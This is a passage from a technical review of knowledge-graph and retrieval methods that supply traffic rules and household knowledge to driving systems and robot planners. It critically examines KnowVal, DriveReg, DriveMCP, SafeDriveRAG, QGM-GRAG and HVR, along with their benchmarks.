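| 10 | Slow down early on winter bridges | 1.2% |

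The first two entries fit the scene well and together account for half the weight. But three of the ten concern ice, snow or winter bridges, and three are headings that contain no instruction. The system may have retrieved the bridge rule because the input contains the word "bridge", though only to say that the car is not on one.

Xia and colleagues report better results overall. On the validation set of nuScenes, the street recordings on which KLDrive's benchmark is based, they judged that 50.1% of retrieved entries fitted the particular scene, 41.8% applied to any scene, and 8.1% were irrelevant. No list of 16 retrieved entries had more than two irrelevant ones.

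Stricter matching would have excluded the bridge rule. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that tags each legal provision with the conditions under which it applies, and retrieves the provision only if the scene meets all of them. A rule tagged "winter" and "bridge" would be retrieved only for a winter scene with a bridge. The method depends on correct tags, but a person can check a tag more easily than a similarity score.

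Retrieval can also guide perception. Along with the rules, the language model lists things the system should check, and the vision-language model looks for them at the next time step. In the puddle scene, the list might include people near the kerb. But if the detectors miss the puddle, the system may never retrieve the puddle rules, and then nothing prompts it to look for a puddle.

### Scoring the paths

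KnowVal works on top of an existing driving network, which supplies 20 candidate paths. For networks that normally produce only one path, Xia and colleagues add random noise to the input features and penalize the network in training when two paths are too close together. A network called a world model then predicts how the scene would develop if the vehicle followed each path.

The value model is another neural network. It takes one path, its predicted consequences and one rule, and returns a number s between −1 (the path breaks the rule) and 1 (the path complies), with 0 for a rule that doesn't apply. The score of path i is the weighted average over the retrieved rules:

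Score(i) = (s₁ + 0.7 s₂ + 0.7² s₃ + … + 0.7¹⁵ s₁₆) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁵)

The car takes the path with the highest score. In the figure for the puddle scene, three paths score −0.76, −0.28 and 0.37.

Because the rule scores are averaged, breaking one rule does not exclude a path. Suppose one path scores 1 on every rule except the ninth, which it breaks outright with −1, for a total of 0.97. Another path scores 1 on everything except the first rule, where a trivial fault earns it −0.1, for a total of 0.67. The car would take the path that breaks a rule outright. The rules are ranked by relevance, not legal force, so the ninth might be a legal duty and the first only friendly advice. Hybrid-Driving's rules, by contrast, can veto an action.

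Xia and colleagues say they trained the value model on a "human-preference dataset" of 160,000 pairs of a path and a rule. The preferences come mostly from the model Qwen-VL-Max, which scored each pair from pictures, following a long written procedure. People then corrected apparent errors.

The printed procedure also conflicts with the main text, assigning 1.0 rather than 0 to a rule that doesn't apply. This makes little difference to the choice of path, because a rule that is irrelevant to all 20 paths adds the same amount to each score. But someone reading the scores can't tell whether a 1 means that the car obeyed the rule or that the rule didn't apply.

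### What retrieval adds to the driving

Xia and colleagues attached KnowVal to five existing driving systems. In nuScenes and NAVSIM, the other road users follow a recording and don't react to the car, but in Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, they do. Bench2Drive's driving score works like the one in the GraphPilot tests.

| Benchmark and measure | Driving system | Alone | With KnowVal |
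|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, collision rate | GenAD | 0.43% | 0.33% |
| nuScenes, collision rate | HENet++ | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | SimLingo | 85.07 | 88.42 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed successfully | SimLingo | 67.27% | 69.03% |
| NAVSIM, combined score | DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| NAVSIM, combined score | iPad | 91.7 | 92.9 |

KnowVal's claim to the lowest collision rate on nuScenes depends on its result with HENet++, where the rate drops by 0.01 percentage points. That would amount to three or four cases even across all 35,000 or so samples in the dataset, which is too few to show an improvement. With GenAD the drop is larger, but the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's also rose from 0.91 to 1.51 metres. Xia and colleagues suggest that KnowVal finds safer paths than the human's. That is possible, but a recording can't confirm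 it, because nobody knows how the other drivers would have reacted to a different path.

The Bench2Drive ablations are more useful, since they separate the rules from the rest of the system.

| Set-up | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo alone | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| Retrieved rules fed straight to the planner, no value model | 84.91 | 67.03% |
| Value model with no rules | 85.92 | 67.69% |
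| Value model with 16 random rules | 86.18 | 67.74% |
| Value model with 16 retrieved and 16 random rules | 87.07 | 67.99% |
| Value model with 16 retrieved rules | 87.61 | 68.40% |
| The same, plus open-ended perception | 88.16 | 68.85% |
| The same, plus feedback from retrieval to perception | 88.42 | 69.03% |

Using retrieved rules instead of random ones raises the driving score by 1.43 points, a bit under half of the total gain, and the success rate by 0.66 points. This is the fairest estimate of what retrieval contributes. The feedback to perception adds only 0.26 points. Xia and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be noise. Feeding the rules straight to the planner didn't help, so the benefit depends on a component that has learned to compare a path with a rule.

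These benchmarks barely measure the behaviour that the graph is meant to improve. Xia and colleagues show examples in which KnowVal slows for a puddle beside pedestrians and does not cross a solid line to overtake in a tunnel, while other systems get both wrong. They note that neither mistake would lower the standard scores. Two examples can't show how often KnowVal gets such cases right. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing planners in simulation on the rules behind 34 traffic signs, but it doesn't measure courtesy.

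### Whether the rule explains the path

The last step of KnowVal's decision can be inspected. Suppose that in the puddle scene the chosen path scored 0.6 on the first rule and the runner-up scored −0.8. Multiplying the difference of 1.4 by the rule's weight of 30.1% gives 0.42 of the 0.65 points between the two paths. A program could truthfully print that the puddle rule accounted for about two thirds of the margin. The Bayes factors in the Alcalá predictor provide the same kind of explanation.

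It is harder to know why the value model gave those scores. A score of −0.8 might mean that the network compared the path with the rule, or only that the path resembled bad driving in general. The second reading has some support, because the value model improved the driving score by 0.85 points even without any rules. The network also receives each rule compressed into a single vector that keeps only the largest value in each position across the clause's tokens. It's unclear whether "must" and "must not" remain distinct in that vector.

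Four published examples support the model. In one scene with a large truck ahead, Xia and colleagues compared a sensible path with a bad one constructed by hand. On the bad path, the score for keeping well away from large vehicles fell from 0.4 to −0.7, and the score for a safe following distance fell from 0.8 to −0.6. The score for taking care near pedestrians at the roadside barely changed, from 0.9 to 0.8, so the network evidently distinguishes between rules in this scene. A stronger test would keep the path fixed and reverse the wording of the rule. If the score stayed the same, the network would be judging the path without using the rule.

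### Rules from the wrong place

A legal rule applies only in a particular place and period. In Boston, drivers may generally turn right at a red light after stopping, but in Singapore they may not. Xia and colleagues don't name the country whose laws they used or describe any field for place or date in the graph. Yet they tested KnowVal on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left.

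*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) measures how an inapplicable rule affects models that answer questions about driving scenes. On questions that depend on regional law, models without special training answered 58% to 63% correctly when the prompt contained the right rule. When it instead contained an inapplicable rule from the same country's handbook, their accuracy fell to between 40% and 46%. The accuracy of a model trained to absorb regional rules fell only from 67% to 63%.

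A model that can disregard a misleading rule because it has learned the correct one might also disregard an amended rule that contradicts its training. The benchmark's results don't settle this, but they give a reason to test models with amended rules as well as misleading ones.

### DriveReg: searching the regulations as text

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DriveReg, which uses a separate collection of documents for each city instead of a knowledge graph. The Boston collection includes city regulations, state law, the Massachusetts driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten driving norms. A vision-language model describes the scene and writes a search query. Vector search then finds the closest paragraphs and the closest sentences within them.

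GPT-4o receives the sentences and checks each possible action twice, first for whether it is legal and then for whether it also follows the safety guidelines. It cites the rules behind each judgement. The software keeps only the actions that pass both checks, so unlike in KnowVal, a good score elsewhere cannot make up for breaking the law. The main weakness is that the method relies on the language model to interpret how the law applies to the scene.

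Cai and colleagues built 500 test scenarios from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore, 360 of them written descriptions and 140 real driving scenes. The table shows how often GPT-4o correctly judged whether an action was legal in the written scenarios.

| Set-up | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved rules | 93% | 95% |
| Full DriveReg, with step-by-step reasoning | 98% | 99% |

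Retrieval matters most in the hard scenarios, which involve regional peculiarities or at least three rules at once. In an example from an earlier version of the study, also titled *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o without retrieval judged it illegal to pass a stopped school bus on a divided road. The Massachusetts manual permits it, and GPT-4o answered correctly when the prompt included the relevant passage.

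The researchers adapted DriveReg from Boston to Singapore by swapping its documents. In a Singapore scene, it correctly ruled out a right turn at a red light. This is only limited evidence of adaptation, because traffic in Singapore keeps left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, and a model that knew only that red means stop would give the same answer. The wider results are more convincing. In the real Singapore scenes, DriveReg judged legality with 91% accuracy, compared with 84% for GPT-4o alone. Cai and colleagues did not run the same scenes with the wrong city's documents, which would have shown how much the answers depend on the text.

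In a road test in Los Angeles, DriveReg ran while a human drove the car. A decision took about two seconds with full reasoning and about one second with only the verdicts. The 2024 version took 0.67 seconds to return verdicts with rule numbers, so it can cite rules quickly even when a written explanation would take too long.

### DriveLegal: choosing between text and graph

DriveLegal (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) interprets traffic law for other software, such as an in-car assistant or a program that analyses incidents. A router sends each question to either vector search or a knowledge graph, and a fine-tuned language model writes a short answer with citations. This division suits law because the graph's links matter mainly for questions about how an offence, an exception and a penalty are related.

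A "trust layer" then scores whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, whether it supports the answer (groundedness), and whether the answer addresses the question. Low groundedness is a sign of hallucination. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, the hybrid retrieval reduces hallucination and improves accuracy.

None of the three scores measures whether the rule is still in force, so an answer based on a repealed rule could pass all three, just as the delivery robot's answer about a broken lift would match its graph. A lawyer could still find the mistake by checking the citation.

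### DriveMCP: a version number for the law

*DriveMCP* (Nadiri, Cina and Rad, 2026) describes software that advises a human driver and keeps track of how old a rule is. It is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside tools, and one of its tools looks up traffic rules.

Each jurisdiction has one or more rule packs, which contain excerpts from the traffic code, tables of signs, and basic conventions such as the unit of speed and which side of the road to drive on. Each pack has a version number and a content hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Each answer records the pack's version and the location of the passage. When passages conflict, the traffic code outranks the official sign table, which outranks other guidance. If doubt remains, the lowest speed limit applies.

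Conventions such as speed units matter as much as the legal clauses. If a car in Germany wrongly used the British pack, it would read a "50" sign as miles per hour and accept 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The log would show that the car used the British pack, so an investigator could see what went wrong.

Nadiri and colleagues tested the system in CARLA on routes that cross from German to British rules. It committed 0.2 infractions per 10 kilometres, compared with 0.9 for the same vision-language model without tools. Removing retrieval from the rules tool raised the rate back to 0.9, so nearly all of the improvement came from looking up the rules. But the lookup depends on reading the signs, and infractions rose to 0.8 when the researchers hid 30% of the speed-limit signs from the system.

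The published formula and constants for deciding when the system intervenes contradict the results, which lowers confidence in the reported figures. With those constants, the system can brake or otherwise intervene only if a risk score exceeds 1.875. The score cannot exceed 1, so the system could never intervene, yet the paper reports 1.8 interventions per 10 kilometres. Either the formula or the constants in the paper must differ from what Nadiri and colleagues ran.

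### When a rule is amended

Unlike the position of a cup, which can change without notice, a law changes on a published date, so a fleet operator can know in advance when a stored rule will become outdated. The four systems use this advantage differently.

| System | What someone has to change | Check on the rule's age |
|---|---|---|
| KnowVal | the clause, its links and its vector; the value model learned from the old wording | none described |
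| DriveReg | the city's documents and their vectors | none described |
| DriveLegal | the text index and the graph; the fine-tuned model may retain the old rule | none in the abstract |
| DriveMCP | the rule pack, and the pack version in the vehicle's settings | compares the passage with the vehicle's settings |

DriveMCP's check detects an old passage only if someone has updated the vehicle's settings. The software then lowers its confidence and gives cautious advice. If the settings are also old, they match the passage and no warning appears. Some rules also have no cautious option. For example, a new duty to give way to buses leaving a stop has no "lower limit" to fall back on.

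DriveReg needs no retraining when a law is amended, but an incomplete update could leave it with a new city regulation and an old state manual. GPT-4o might then receive both, and Cai and colleagues don't say which takes precedence. The effect of an amendment is least certain in KnowVal. Replacing a clause is easy, but KnowVal's value model would have to score a rule it never saw in training, and Xia and colleagues don't say whether their test data included such rules.

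Nobody has shown that any of these systems responds correctly to an amendment to the law. Xia, Cai, Nadiri and their respective colleagues report no such test, and the DriveLegal abstract mentions none. Nadiri and colleagues list outdated packs as a failure mode of their system but do not measure the effect. They corrupted the signs, speed limits and road users that the system perceived, but not the field that records which country the car is in.

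The experiment would require few resources, and DriveReg's written scenarios would suit it. A researcher could reverse the turn-on-red provision in the Boston documents, rerun the scenarios that involve it, and count how many verdicts change. A second run with both versions in the collection would show which one GPT-4o cites.

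## SafeDriveRAG and QGM-GRAG: graph retrieval on safety and theory questions

Retrieved rules are hard to evaluate inside a driving system because the planner and the simulator also affect the score. Exam questions are a cleaner test because each has an agreed answer, and a researcher can put the same question to the same model with and without the retrieved text. In *SafeDriveRAG*, Ye, Qi and colleagues (2025) take this approach with SafeDrive228K, their benchmark of 228,000 road-safety questions, and a graph-retrieval method that helps small vision-language models answer them. The largest models they tested have seven billion parameters, a size they consider feasible for a computer inside a car.

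### The questions

SafeDrive228K has 18 sub-tasks in three groups.

| Group | Questions | Source | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 102,000 | 9,331 videos of real accidents | which law a driver broke, who had right of way |
| Corner cases | 69,000 | 9,768 images of rare road situations | how to react to an unexpected obstacle |
| Traffic safety commonsense | 57,000 | driving tests and safety documents | signs, rules, everyday conduct |

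For accidents and corner cases, a vision-language model generated the questions and answers from descriptions of each scene. Scripts then removed malformed entries, and GPT-4o-mini checked the rest for logical consistency. Ten people with driving experience reviewed the answers that this process flagged as unreasonable. A wrong answer that GPT-4o-mini did not flag could therefore remain in the benchmark.

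One sample question asks which safety procedures a driver might have overlooked during a three-point turn. In option A, the driver crosses the road to the left without first making sure that it is clear. In option B, the driver backs up to the right kerb without a look over the shoulder. Option C is using the left signal, not the right one, before pulling over, and option D is steering left in reverse when the car should go right. SafeDriveRAG answers A, B and D. But according to the passage it retrieved, the driver should signal right before pulling over, so C is a mistake too. Ye and colleagues don't print the reference answer beside the example. If that answer leaves out C, a model that followed the passage would lose marks.

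### Building the graph

The knowledge source contains about 1.32 million tokens of traffic law, driving guides and accident-response manuals. Software splits it into passages of up to 1,200 tokens, each repeating the last 100 tokens of the one before so that a sentence at the boundary isn't lost.

Each passage and each important image becomes a node, and a placeholder in the text records where each image belongs. The remaining nodes are entities, such as "three-point turn" or "left turn signal", each with a short description. Links connect entities to related entities and to the passages they come from. As in KnowVal, the graph is mainly an index to the original text.

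### Searching it

The vision-language model first extracts keywords from the question. For the three-point turn question, it extracted "three-point turn", "pull over" and "left curb". The last is a mistake, since the question mentions only the right kerb, but the search still found the entity "right curb" because it compares learned vectors.

From the entities that match the keywords, the search follows links outwards up to a fixed distance. It keeps the five entities closest to the keywords, collects the passages attached to them, and scores each passage c for the question q:

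S(c) = α × Σ s(q, v) × λᵏ + (1 − α) × s(q, c)

Here s measures similarity, v is an entity, k is the number of links between v and the starting point, λ discounts distant entities, and α sets the balance between entities and passage text. Suppose α and λ are both 0.5. One passage has a similarity of 0.7 to the question and belongs to two entities, a starting point with similarity 0.8 and an entity one link away with similarity 0.6. It scores 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.90. Another passage has a higher similarity to the question, 0.9, but belongs only to the second entity. It scores 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60, so it ranks below the first passage, although it would rank above it on passage similarity alone.

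This example assumes that the sum covers only the entities attached to the passage. The published formula instead sums over every entity the search found, which adds the same amount to every passage and so doesn't affect their ranking. If the software follows that formula exactly, the graph only determines which passages are considered, and ordinary text similarity ranks them.

The three best passages, the five entities and any linked images then go into the model's prompt with the question and the video or picture. The model writes the answer, and no program checks it against the passages.

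Another published example is a multiple-choice question about which law a driver broke in an accident video. The options name Articles 22 and 43 of China's road safety law and Article 72 of the implementing regulations. The search returns Article 43, on keeping a safe distance, and the model chooses it. But the options already contain the words "Article 43", and software in a crashed car would have no such list to search with. The same search also returned advice about motorway lines, apparently from another country's handbook. Ye and colleagues combined Chinese and foreign material and, as with KnowVal, describe no labels for country or date.

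For a question about traffic cones, the search returned an entity named "traffic cone signage" but described as a traffic-light sign. The printed part of the model's answer doesn't repeat the mistake, but the example shows that an automatically built graph can attach a true description to the wrong thing.

### Scores with and without retrieval

Ye and colleagues tested five models. The table's combined score covers multiple-choice and open questions. The other columns show accuracy on multiple-choice questions with one correct option and on those with several. Each cell gives the result without retrieval, then with graph retrieval.

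| Model | Combined score | One correct option | Several correct options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 44.89 → 57.38 | 54.91 → 65.43 | 46.20 → 48.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 53.14 → 60.18 | 61.42 → 67.81 | 58.70 → 58.17 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 20.57 → 29.52 | 22.90 → 36.51 | 13.18 → 10.89 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 48.32 → 57.24 | 57.51 → 65.50 | 38.25 → 42.49 |
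| Phi-4-multimodal, 4.5 billion | 43.16 → 51.55 | 37.88 → 51.42 | 48.23 → 45.19 |

Every combined score rose, by 9.2 points on average. The smaller Qwen model with retrieval beat the larger one without it, which matters when a vehicle has limited computing power.

Almost all of the gain came on questions with one correct option, where accuracy rose by an average of 10.4 points. On questions with several correct options, it rose by only 0.2 points, and three of the five models got worse. Ye and colleagues don't discuss these losses. A passage supporting one option may draw the model's attention away from the others. Phi-4 may also have tended to select several options whatever the question, since without retrieval it did better on questions with several correct options, which are harder to guess. If the passages made it select fewer options, its accuracy would rise on questions with one correct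 option and fall on those with several, as it did. Counting the options selected in each run would test this.

The combined score is hard to interpret. For three of the five models it rose by more than either the multiple-choice score or the open-question score, which cannot happen if the two have fixed weights. Different weights for the three task groups might account for it. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by 7.5 points on average. The open questions are weaker evidence because their score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text. An unsafe answer such as "Change lane, then check for traffic" could score well because it shares nearly all its words with the safe instruction.

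The gains also differ between groups. These are averages over the five models.

| Group | No retrieval | Graph retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 40.31 | 45.04 | 4.73 |
| Corner cases | 45.02 | 53.81 | 8.79 |
| Traffic safety commonsense | 40.71 | 55.28 | 14.57 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the small gain on accidents to truncation. A video, five entities and three long passages can exceed a small model's input limit, so the software cuts the input short. The subject matter probably contributes too, since right-of-way rules from a handbook don't help a model see which car entered the junction first.

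### Graph retrieval against text retrieval

All the gains so far are relative to no retrieval, so they don't show whether the graph was necessary. Ye and colleagues compared graph retrieval with retrieval that doesn't use a graph in only one test, which used the larger Qwen model on a tenth of the commonsense questions.

| Method | Score | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text retrieval | 60.18% | 46 seconds |
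| MiniRAG, an earlier graph method | 61.26% | 9,520 seconds |
| SafeDriveRAG | 62.07% | 884 seconds |

SafeDriveRAG leads text retrieval by 1.9 points. If the sample contained about 5,700 questions, chance alone could move each score by about 1.3 points either way, so this small lead may be real, but the lead over MiniRAG could easily be noise. Retrieval raised scores on commonsense questions by an average of 14.57 points. That average covers five models and this test only one, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model relevant text, whatever the retrieval method. The text-retrieval score is identical to the larger Qwen model's combined score with graph retrieval in the main table, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

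The graph search took 19 times as long as the text search. If the times cover all 5,700 questions, the graph search took about 0.16 seconds per question and the text search about 0.008. A delay of 0.16 seconds is tolerable when answering a passenger's question. On the same assumption, MiniRAG would take about 1.7 seconds. Ye and colleagues don't report the storage the graph needs or the resources needed to build it.

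The type of graph matters, as *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows with a different document, the American manual that regulates traffic signs, signals and road markings. The GEMS-RAG graph has 8,240 nodes and 18,245 links, many of which follow the manual's own structure, such as a section citing a figure or a figure depicting a sign. On 150 questions, a generic graph method found the relevant evidence much less often than BM25, a keyword search that gives rare words more weight. GEMS-RAG did better than both. Its share of answers with full marks was also 48 to 50 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor's.

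Removing the reranker lowered the overall score by 4.65 points out of 100, compared with 0.22 for removing the preference for sections named in the question and 0.02 for removing the filter that discards unnecessary figures. The reranker is a model that reads the question and each shortlisted passage together and puts the passages in order, without using the graph. Azad and colleagues didn't test the system with the graph removed, so the graph's contribution remains unmeasured.

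The reranker also weakens one of the system's better ideas, which is to rank provisions partly by legal force. The manual labels each provision as a standard, guidance, an option or supporting information, and the first search favours binding provisions over advice. The reranker then sorts the shortlist by text alone, so legal force affects only whether a passage reaches the shortlist. The answering model still sees the labels.

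The graph has a clearer use after the model writes its answer. The software checks the graph for every section, figure and table that the model cites, and rejects citations to any that don't exist, though the model can still misreport what a real section says.

### When the exam and the handbook share a source

Part of SafeDriveRAG's largest gain may come from how Ye and colleagues assembled the material. They collected about 1,100 documents and added a dataset by Lu, Yao and colleagues (2024) that contains driving handbooks and test questions. They then split this material, putting the handbooks and safety guides into the knowledge source and using the driving tests as the commonsense questions.

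This is fair, since learner drivers also revise from the book behind the exam, but it means that the answer to a commonsense question is probably somewhere in the store, often in similar words. The group whose questions most closely match the store also shows the largest gain, which is consistent with an effect of overlap, although truncation could produce part of the same pattern. Handbooks sometimes include practice questions too, and Ye and colleagues don't report checking the knowledge source for copies of test questions.

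Their experiments therefore measure how well a model uses a rule that is available, and give little evidence of how it handles a situation that the handbooks don't cover. Removing the source passage for a random half of the questions would test both cases. The experiments also lack a control with irrelevant text, such as the random rules used in the KnowVal tests.

Scores for each kind of question would help too. Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, found that models handle basic traffic rules well but struggle with numbers, right of way and variations in signs. Retrieval can supply a speed limit the model fails to recall. It is less likely to help with a right-of-way question if the model can state the rule but misreads the junction.

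### QGM-GRAG and the British theory test

QGM-GRAG was developed in response to language models' poor results on questions from the British driving theory test, which requires 43 correct answers out of 50, or 86%, to pass. In *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues at the University of Essex, Wuhan University of Technology and other institutions tested models on 617 text-only questions and 109 with a picture. One picture question shows a cyclist approaching a roundabout in the left lane while signalling right, and asks why. The answer is that the cyclist is slower and more vulnerable.

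| Model | Text questions | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.60% | 79.82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.35% | 77.06% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, a small model | 70.83% | cannot read pictures |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small model | not tested here | 57.80% |

The researchers averaged the two columns. This gives GPT-4o 88.21%, a pass, and Claude 85.21%, a narrow fail, but one passage of the paper counts Claude as passing. Averaging gives the picture questions half the weight, although they are only 15% of the total. Weighting every question equally gives Claude about 91%. The small models, which are the ones that could run on a vehicle's own computer, failed by a wide margin with either method.

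Pei, He and colleagues (2026) responded with QGM-GRAG (question-guided multimodal graph-based retrieval-augmented generation) in *Enhancement of Large Language Models Driving Knowledge*. The method joins written rules and the meanings of traffic signs in one graph, so a picture of a give-way sign, for example, can lead to the rule about giving way. It is question-guided because it combines a paragraph's vector with signals that a language model generates from the question. A paragraph about roundabouts could therefore match differently depending on whether the question concerns signalling or cyclists.

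The abstract reports an improvement of more than 10% on theory tests but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the original score. MiniCPM3-4B would rise from 70.83% to about 81% if it gained ten points, and to about 78% if it gained a tenth of its score. Neither gain would be enough to pass, which would take over 15 points. The abstract doesn't claim that any small model passed. It also doesn't compare graph retrieval with ordinary text retrieval, so it can't settle whether the graph works better, which SafeDriveRAG's small lead leaves open.

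Pei and colleagues went further than Ye and colleagues by asking whether better knowledge of driving theory leads to better decisions. They rewrote theory questions as realistic driving scenarios, had the models decide what to do, and used a GPT-4o-based evaluator to grade the decisions on qualities such as safety and situational awareness. QGM-GRAG improved performance by more than 13%.

This is evidence that the retrieved knowledge is still useful when the model has to propose an action instead of choosing from a list. But the scenarios come from the exam questions, so the rule that answers a question also resolves its scenario, and any overlap between the graph and the exam carries over to the scenarios. The decisions are text, and no real or simulated car carried them out. GPT-4o, the grader, got a fifth of the picture questions wrong in the group's earlier test, so it might approve a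 decision based on a misread sign.

Overlap is less of a concern for the result on LingoQA, a set of questions about real driving videos, because its questions don't come from the theory test. Pei and colleagues report an average improvement of 44.87% on LingoQA. If that is relative to the original score, it could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 50% to 72%, which would lead to very different conclusions about whether a small model is ready to advise a driver.

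## HVR: a household robot planner whose plans are checked by rules

A household robot needs a whole sequence of actions, and one impossible step can ruin the rest. *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio, 2025) describes HVR (hierarchical planning, verification and retrieval), a planner for a robot in a simulated kitchen. A language model writes the plan using facts from a knowledge graph, and a program tests the plan against rules before the robot moves.

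### The kitchen and its graph

HVR uses the ontology OntoThor, which Cornelio and Diab (2024) introduced in *Recover* for the kitchens of AI2-THOR, a 3D home simulator. It has classes for objects, actions, sounds, spatial relations and people, including classes such as "Celiac" and "Vegan" for people with dietary needs. It also records properties, such as pots being fillable and ceramic plates being breakable.

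When a task starts, HVR copies the ontology into a new graph and adds the individual objects, such as apple-1 under the class Apple. The software logs each of the robot's actions as an event, followed by an observation containing scene-graph triples such as (knife-1, inside, robot-gripper). It also records the sounds it recognizes as triples. The graph holds the current state of the kitchen and a history of how it got there. These facts only need to last for one task, so HVR avoids the harder problem of keeping a graph correct over weeks of use.

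### From a request to a list of actions

The language model first receives the request and a list of every object in the kitchen, and names the objects it predicts the task will require. Software matches each name to a node in the knowledge graph by comparing vectors. A symbolic query then returns the object's properties, current state and location. If the model omits the cabinet, the planning prompt won't include the fact that the cabinet is closed.

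Next, the model divides the task into macro actions, which are short subtasks in plain language, such as "Pick up the bottle of wine". It then expands each one into atomic actions, the commands that the simulator can carry out. Retrieval runs again before each expansion because earlier steps change the kitchen. Slicing a tomato, for example, creates slices that were not in the graph. If the model writes a command that doesn't exist, the software substitutes the valid command with the closest meaning, which may not be what the plan needed.

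The rules for atomic actions follow PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain defines the possible actions, and the problem gives the starting state and the goal. A simplified rule for picking something up looks like this:

```
(:action pick_up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (pickupable ?x) (near ?x) (hand_empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (hand_empty))))
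```

The symbol ?x stands for any object. The robot may pick up ?x only if ?x is the kind of thing it can lift, the robot is near it, and the robot's hand is empty. Afterwards the robot is holding ?x and its hand is no longer empty.

A classical planner searches for a sequence of such actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. HVR has the language model propose the sequence and uses the rules only to test it. The validator, a short Python program, starts from the state in the graph. For each action in turn, it checks the preconditions and then applies the effects. It stops at the first unmet condition and reports the step and the condition.

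### Serving wine

"Serve wine" is the shortest task in the experiments. In this invented version, someone asks for a cup of wine on the table. In the graph, bottle-1 and cup-1 are on countertop-1. The robot's hand is empty. The model writes three macro actions (pick up the bottle, pour wine into the cup, and put the cup on the table) and expands them into seven atomic actions.

| Step | Action | Conditions | State afterwards |
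|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | navigate_to_obj(bottle-1) | none | near the bottle |
| 2 | pick_up(bottle-1) | near the bottle, hand empty | holding the bottle |
| 3 | navigate_to_obj(cup-1) | none | near the cup |
| 4 | pour(bottle-1, cup-1) | holding the bottle, near the cup | wine in the cup |
| 5 | pick_up(cup-1) | near the cup, hand empty | condition violated |
| 6 | navigate_to_obj(table-1) | none | not reached |
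| 7 | put_on(cup-1, table-1) | holding the cup, near the table | not reached |

The mistake in step 5 is realistic. The simulated robot has one arm, but Cornelio and Diab found that GPT-4 often planned as if it had two, even when the prompt specified one.

The validator reports that step 5 fails because the hand is not empty. The software passes this message back to the language model, with the macro action, the steps so far and one example of a correction. The model inserts `put_on(bottle-1, countertop-1)` before step 5. A fixed routine that doesn't use a language model then adds the missing navigation, first to the countertop and then back to the cup. All ten steps of the repaired plan pass. If the repair had introduced another error, the loop would have continued, up to 50 steps for each macro action.

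Like KLDrive's trace, the validator's message faithfully explains only part of the process. It explains the repair, but not why the model chose this plan over another, such as carrying the cup to the table first and pouring there.

The software also uses the rules to detect failures while the robot is working. After each action, it compares the state that the rules predict with the scene graph from the camera. If the bottle slips out during step 3, the predicted state still has it in the gripper but the scene graph does not, so the software reports a failure. Cornelio and Diab tested a similar check in *Recover*. Their rules detected every failure in the cases they analysed, while a language model given the same observations detected only about half. Fixing failures was harder. With advice from the ontology, GPT-4 wrote a successful recovery in about 70% of cases, but the robot went on to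 finish only 59% of the easier tasks and 33% of the longer ones.

### What each part contributes

Petruzzellis and colleagues tested HVR on 12 kitchen tasks, from serving wine (8 steps) to setting the table and serving a vegan meal (41 steps). They compared each plan with a reference plan that contains only the necessary steps. Plan correctness is the share of the reference plan that the model's plan completes before its first mistake, and extra steps don't lower it. The table also gives the number of tasks with a completely correct plan, counted from the paper's detailed results, because a score of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of the tasks succeeded.

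| Set-up | Gemini 1.5 Flash: plan correctness | Complete plans | Phi-3: plan correctness | Complete plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HVR | 94.19% | 10 of 12 | 59.66% | 3 of 12 |
| Without retrieval | 85.27% | 5 of 12 | 18.62% | 0 of 12 |
| Without verification | 49.01% | 3 of 12 | 54.32% | 1 of 12 |
| Without hierarchy | 30.21% | 1 of 12 | 19.90% | 0 of 12 |
| Retrieval only | 23.67% | 1 of 12 | 17.73% | 1 of 12 |
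| Language model alone | 17.72% | 1 of 12 | 11.79% | 0 of 12 |

Without hierarchy, Gemini loses 64 points and Phi-3 loses 40. The study didn't test hierarchy alone, so its results don't show how much dividing the task would help without the other parts.

Retrieval raises Phi-3's score by 41 points and Gemini's by only 9. Without retrieval, the prompt contains the whole graph, and the model has to find the relevant facts itself. The prompt for each macro action also includes instructions, examples and the steps so far. Petruzzellis and colleagues say Gemini probably gains so little because it accepts far more tokens than the tested version of Phi-3, which accepts only about 4,000. Irrelevant objects may also distract a small model more, even when the whole prompt fits. Used alone, retrieval raises Phi-3's score by only 6 points, which suggests that a short list of objects helps mainly when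 the subtask is short too.

The pattern is reversed for verification, with a gain of 45 points for Gemini and 5 for Phi-3. The validator checks both models' plans against the same rules, but the language model has to make the repair, so error messages help little if it can't act on them. After correction, the share of macro actions with a valid block of atomic actions rose from 16% to 80% for Gemini, but only from 27% to 37% for Phi-3.

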